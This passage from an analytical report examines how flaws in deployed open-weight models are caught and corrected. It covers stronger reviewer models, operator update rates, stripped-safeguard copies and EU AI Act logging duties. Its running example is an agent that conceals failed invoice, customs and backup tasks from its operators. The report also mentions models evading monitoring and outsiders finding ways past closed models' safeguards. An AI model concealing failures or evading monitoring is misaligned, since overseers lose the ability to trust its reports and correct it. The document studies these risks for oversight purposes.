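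A stronger reviewer helps if it has the right information and finishes in time. A reviewer that reads only the draft summary can't notice a missing allergy, so it needs the patient's record as well. A review that finishes after the draft takes effect can only assess the harm already done.

In the competition, attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. Most tricks that fool a weak agent should therefore fail against a stronger reviewer, which supports the sceptic. But an attacker skilled enough to fool the reviewer could probably fool the agent with the same attack, so the two layers protect less than two independent ones would. When a flaw is accidental, the reviewer is limited mainly by what it can see.

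### Why a stronger reviewer may stay outside

The reasons operators choose open models are often also reasons to refuse review by a closed model. In *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology* (2025), Chang, Xu and Wei, three neurosurgeons at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, name data privacy and cost among the main obstacles to using language models in medicine. Lv and colleagues found that every hospital whose deployment method they could establish ran DeepSeek on its own machines. They attribute this partly to government policy and partly to the difficulty of removing patients' identities from records.

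A hospital would have to send out the records it chose an open model to keep in-house if it wanted a closed model to check the summaries. It could remove names first, but the difficulty of doing that is part of why hospitals moved towards local models. Some developers may offer special arrangements for sensitive data, but a hospital whose rules keep all data on site couldn't use them.

Control systems have a similar problem. CISA advises operators not to share sensitive data with models that outsiders host, and to send data out of the control network in one direction only, so that nobody can get in through the connection. This is sound protection against intruders. A reviewer on the business network can still read the exported data, but it can't stop a pump and has to warn a person, who may be asleep. That is probably too slow for a setting that becomes dangerous within 20 minutes, but it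 may be good enough for a fault that recurs every few days.

Stronger models also cost more to run. Lv and colleagues estimate that a hospital pays 100,000 to 300,000 yuan a year for hardware to run a 32-billion-parameter version of R1, and at least 2 million for the full 671-billion-parameter version. Four of the ten regional hospitals they examined chose only the smaller version. A hospital that chose it to save money is unlikely to pay seven to twenty times as much for the full version to check it.

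A reviewer that read only 5% of the 400 daily summaries in the example would find a missing allergy about once every 25 days. By then the model would have produced about 20 summaries with the same fault, and doctors would have caught some of them. Sampling would reveal the pattern but wouldn't help most of the affected patients.

The reviewer could also be an open model, since the defence argument works as long as the reviewer is stronger than the model it checks. By late 2026, a hospital still running R1 could download a much better open model and keep its records inside the building. A model from a different developer would also be less likely to have the same hidden flaw. A hospital with one small machine could perhaps run a newer model of similar size, such as Qwen3.6-27B, at night, when doctors write few summaries. That reviewer would catch a missing allergy some hours late, which is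 soon enough for most patients but not for one who took the drug that evening.

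## Who would notice and correct a flaw in products built on an open model?

A hospital reviewer can catch one bad summary, but the flaw stays in the model that wrote it. Someone has to recognise the pattern, tell people who can repair the model, and get the repair onto every machine that runs it. One company can do nearly all of this for a closed model, but for an open model the work falls to people who may not know of one another.

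### From discovery to repair

If the distributor had rented a closed model instead of downloading an open one, evidence of each failure its agent concealed would have passed through the provider's servers. That evidence would include an error message from a software tool and a later report that didn't mention it. The provider might have found the pattern itself or heard about it from a customer. It could then have changed the model for every customer, including those who hadn't noticed the problem, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o.

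When the distributor runs the model on its own server, the same evidence is stored only there. The developer learns of a problem only if the distributor's staff notice it, work out that the model caused it and know whom to tell. The developer can then publish a corrected version, but it has no list of the people running the old one. Each operator has to hear about the new version, decide whether it is worth the trouble, test it and install it.

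A closed provider also sees many customers at once. Suppose 1,000 companies like the distributor each do 200 tasks a day with the same closed model, and the provider reads one task record in every 1,000, or 200 a day. If one task in 500 contains a concealed failure, the provider finds one about every two and a half days. If the distributor read its own records at the same rate, it would read one every five days and take almost seven years, on average, to find a concealed failure. Reading ten a day would cut that to 50 days, but the distributor's staff would need a reason to start reading them.

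In practice a provider sees less than this, because contracts often restrict what it may read. Tse and colleagues also note that providers of closed models have only a limited view of what customers do with them. Tse and colleagues still treat the loss of visibility as a distinct risk of open release, because a developer can't observe how people use the weights or trace a harm back to its source. They list this risk under misuse, but it hinders the search for accidental flaws just as much.

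One of the two accident risks on their list is that when many applications depend on a few open models, one unresolved flaw can make them all fail at about the same time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a model's ability to get around monitoring among the flaws that downstream developers can inherit. Such a flaw would make all the later steps harder.

Developers of open models have some ways to detect flaws after release. Tse and colleagues suggest that they monitor publicly hosted versions of their models, share early warnings with other companies and look for problems on comparable closed services. A developer such as DeepSeek, which sells access to models it also publishes, can look for flaws in its own traffic. That would probably reveal a common flaw, but it could miss one that appears only after a company fine-tunes the model or connects it to an unusual harness. Tse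 and colleagues concede that indirect signals do not close the gap in monitoring.

### Who keeps the records

An operator can't recognise a concealed failure without a record of what the agent did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that the people who build an agent make it record its inputs, the tools it used, the results and the plans it rejected. The people who deploy it should protect those records from tampering and set up alerts. For the distributor, the harness must write the record, because an agent that conceals a failure leaves it out of its own reports.

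Where an agent runs seems to affect whether anyone else can study it. *AgentLogs* (2026) collects the session logs that agents on GitHub's cloud service leave in public projects, without developers having to opt in. It drew on about 50 times as many projects as an earlier collection, which covered only developers who had installed a particular logging tool and then published its records. Part of the difference may reflect how many people use GitHub's service. The comparison is also about where agents run, not whether their models are open, since a closed model can power an agent on a developer's laptop.

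It is hard to know what records commercial agents keep. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents for the *2025 AI Agent Index*, using public information and correspondence with the developers. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 63% of the safety entries were blank for agents that automate business work, the category closest to the distributor's, compared with 43% for chat agents. A company may keep excellent logs without describing them publicly, so a blank entry isn't evidence of bad practice, but it often leaves a buyer unable to tell good practice from bad before choosing a product. The index includes agents that run on closed models, so this lack of disclosure isn't limited to open ones.

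### Do operators install corrections?

The most relevant evidence comes from two measurements of related behaviour, one covering the software that runs open models and the other covering the models used in open-source projects.

Ollama is a free program that downloads an open model and runs it on the user's own machine. It has no built-in password check, and some common ways of installing it make the model reachable from the internet. Anyone who finds such a server may be able to use its model, delete it or add another. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet for these servers daily for a year. They found 10,473 on 14 February 2025 and 16,059 on 13 February 2026. Of the 152,137 addresses they saw, 26% appeared on only one day, and only 10% appeared on at least 90 days.

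The researchers then chose five security flaws in Ollama and followed the servers that ran versions without the fixes. By the end of the year, only 0.43% to 2.90% of these servers had upgraded, depending on the flaw. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared, and the rest still ran a version without the fix. Even among the servers that remained, at most about one in twelve had upgraded. For each flaw, between 882 and 1,796 new addresses running versions without the fix also appeared after the starting date. A release from 2024 was the most common version over the whole year.

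The share of servers vulnerable to one flaw, which could expose login tokens, fell from 55% to 24% in seven months. This was mostly because old servers disappeared and new ones ran newer software, rather than because operators repaired their systems.

Xu and colleagues could identify servers only by internet address, so an operator who upgraded and moved to a new address would look like one server disappearing and another appearing. They also saw only servers that people had left open to the internet, which probably belong to less careful operators than average. The most common model on these servers has 135 million parameters, so many of the servers may be experiments that nobody depends on. The distributor's server would not appear in the scan if its staff set it up properly. The figures describe updates to Ollama itself, and an operator who upgrades Ollama may keep running an old model.

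*When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,814 pairs of successive releases from open-source projects that use downloaded models. Developers changed a model in 14.4% of the pairs and a software library in 38.1%. Of 1,426 changes to models, 89% added a model and only 3% replaced one with another. Developers therefore tended to add new models while keeping their old ones.

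Libraries usually have numbered versions, and updating a library to a newer version was the most common kind of change. A corrected model is often released under a new name, and developers get no notice that it repairs the old one. Projects also documented only 38% of their model changes, compared with 67% of a sample of library changes, which makes it harder to find out later which model a product used. But many of the models in the study were older and simpler than an agent's language model. Banyongrakkul and colleagues also did not check whether a corrected version existed in each case, so a project that kept its model may not have missed a correction.

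Operators also have good reasons to hesitate before replacing a flawed model. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) argues that releases with better safety are infrequent and costly to deploy, so people go on using models with known gaps. It proposes a small add-on for operators to attach to every input, which would steer the old model towards the behaviour of a safer one. Such a patch would be easier to adopt than a new model, but operators would still have to hear about it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) considers companies that take a fine-tuned model from a public site without knowing exactly how its maker trained it. They have to choose whether to use it, block it or patch it, usually without repeating the original developer's safety training.

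Sometimes there will be no official correction. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out that the developer of an open model may stop publishing improved versions or keep the next ones private. An operator can train the old model further, but without the original data and methods may eventually be unable to improve it. Closed models also lose support when providers retire them, but customers then have to switch models, so they can't stay on a flawed version by default.

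### Copies that no correction reaches

The clearest counts of modified copies cover models whose safeguards people removed on purpose. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) used a keyword search and found about 7,000 on Hugging Face in November 2025. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 12,360 repositories, or download pages, up to early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 held original modified models and 8,164 held compressed copies that are easier to run on ordinary computers. Most of the rest were mixtures of several models.

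The two totals do not show that the number nearly doubled in four months, because 10a Labs searched for more terms in several languages and used an AI model to discard about 30% of the results as false positives. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) gives a better indication of growth because it follows a single label for one method of removing refusals. Hugging Face listed about 600 models under that label in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026.

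These modifications are tampering and mostly matter for misuse, but they are relevant here because correcting the original model doesn't change any of the copies. On average, other people had repackaged each modified model 2.4 times, so removing the original page leaves the copies available. An accidental flaw would survive in the same way in harmless versions, such as those fine-tuned for accounting or translation. To fix it, their makers would have to start again from the corrected model, and many have probably moved on to other projects.

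### What the law asks of developers and operators

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers, companies that modify models, and companies that use them. Open models are exempt from only some of these duties.

| Who | Main duty | Are open models exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it | Yes, if the licence is free and open and the weights are public |
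| Developer of a model with systemic risk (roughly, one of the most capable) | Evaluate and attack-test the model, track and report serious incidents, keep it secure | No |
| Company that modifies a model | Take on a developer's duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk | Not from this rule |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Make the system record events automatically and allow people to oversee it; keep the logs for at least six months | No |
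| Company that uses a high-risk system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | No |

The exemption in the first row, from Article 53 of the Act, means developers don't have to inform the companies that build on their models. Much about an open model is public anyway, but its known weaknesses may not be. Developers of the most capable open models must report serious incidents, but they can report only the ones they learn about.

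*Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes the rules on logs and oversight in Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, and stresses that keeping a log and overseeing a system are separate duties. A hospital could store six months of perfect records that nobody reads. None of these four articles obliges an operator to install a corrected model. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review. Article 2 largely exempts open-source AI systems from the Act unless somebody sells them or uses them for a high-risk purpose. Processing a private company's invoices is almost certainly not a high-risk purpose, so the distributor would have no legal duty to keep its agent's logs.

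Current American arrangements barely cover open models after release. The White House's voluntary cyber reviews exclude them, The Next Web reported. In September 2026, six American companies signed a separate accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Several of the six, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, publish open models, so the accord may affect how they test those models before release. But it is voluntary, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have not signed it.

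Developers mostly decide for themselves how much to test. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, compare OpenAI's gpt-oss with the open models that followed it in 2025. OpenAI delayed its release for more testing and fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous someone could make it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without reporting comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Such standards would mainly help before release, and a regulator would need another way to find flaws afterwards.

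Rules for other products show what that might look like. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) notes that international rules require car makers to be able to trace their software from end to end, while AI agents in power systems, robotics and communications networks face no equivalent requirement. It predicts that the first general rule on agents' records will come only after an accident. For open models, a regulator could also ask hosting sites to label versions with known flaws and pass warnings on to people who downloaded them. Tse and colleagues see hosting sites as the natural place for such controls because they remain in contact with users after the developer has lost track of them. The warnings would not reach someone who got the files from a friend or downloaded them years ago without an account.

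Even a willing regulator would have trouble deciding whom to hold responsible. Casper and colleagues note that an open model may pass through many people in several countries before it reaches a user, and any of them can introduce a fault. If the distributor had taken a version that a stranger fine-tuned for accounting, compressed it and added its own harness, the concealed failures could have come from the fine-tuning, the compression or the harness. Tse and colleagues consider it an open question who is responsible for harmful modifications.

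### What open models make easier

Anyone can examine an open model's weights, and much of what people know about flaws in released models came from doing so. After an accident, a researcher can test the exact version involved, which may no longer be available if the model is closed. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) makes the same point about experiments, which nobody can repeat on a closed model after the provider retires it.

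An open model also stays the same until its operator changes it. The same work cites a test of whether AI models can tell if a number is prime, in which results from the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60%. A provider that corrects its model centrally can therefore introduce a new flaw to everyone as quickly as it removes an old one.

Access to the traffic also does not guarantee that a provider will notice or act. Outside evaluators identified the problem with GPT-4o, and OpenAI did not act on several early signs of the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of methods for getting past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models are closed, so their developers could in principle watch for such attempts. Those methods concern misuse, but they show that outsiders find faults in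 closed models too. Once outsiders find a fault, the developer of a closed model still has the advantage of being able to repair the model everywhere.

### Open weights or careless operators?

The Ollama figures suggest that open weights are only part of the problem. Fixes for Ollama are free and have clear version numbers, but very few of the exposed servers received one. Operators who neglect such fixes would probably neglect updates to almost any program, and would be unlikely to read the logs of a closed model.

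The same projects changed their libraries more than twice as often as their models. Part of the gap arises because an outdated library may stop working with the rest of the software, forcing even a careless developer to act. An old model keeps running, so a flawed one is easier to forget.

A hosting service can correct an open model for all its customers at once, even though the weights are public. The problem therefore arises when companies run the model themselves, which open weights make possible and which small companies choose for sensible reasons of cost and privacy. Flaws go unnoticed mainly because small operators check little, as they would with any model, and stay uncorrected mainly because nobody else can fix a copy that an operator runs itself.

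The effect of openness also depends on the operator. A large hospital with its own testing team loses relatively little by using an open model, and it may prefer to choose when its model changes. A distributor with a few IT staff loses the only other party that might have noticed or repaired a fault. For accidents, the difference between these two operators may matter more than the differences between models, which most arguments about open models focus on.

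### What a stronger model would have caught at the distributor

Other organisations may notice some of the agent's failures, and a stronger model could help them do so.

| What went wrong | Who outside could notice | Would a stronger model elsewhere have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice goes unpaid | The supplier | Probably, but so would an ordinary payment reminder |
| The company pays an invoice it should have disputed | Hardly anyone, since the supplier gains | Probably not |
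| A customs form never arrives | The customs office or the carrier | Probably, perhaps after the goods are held up |
| A backup fails | Nobody | No |
| The trial of 300 tasks misses the flaw | Researchers who test the same model | Possibly, but their findings would have to reach the company |
| The company still runs year-old weights | The developer knows that newer ones exist, but not who runs the old ones | No |

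The fifth row describes the most realistic way for outside experts to help. If researchers had run a test like *AgentDecept* on the distributor's model, the result might already be public. But the staff would have had to come across the paper, see that it applied to their invoices and customs forms, and decide to act on it.

A stronger model that read the agent's records would probably find most concealed failures in all three kinds of work. If the agent uses 50,000 tokens for each of its 200 daily tasks, reading everything with Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $40 a day at October 2026 prices, not counting the reviewer's output. This review would also send customer data outside the building, which the company chose an open model to avoid. For the backups, a short script that checks each night whether a new file exists and has a plausible size would catch many failures at almost no cost.
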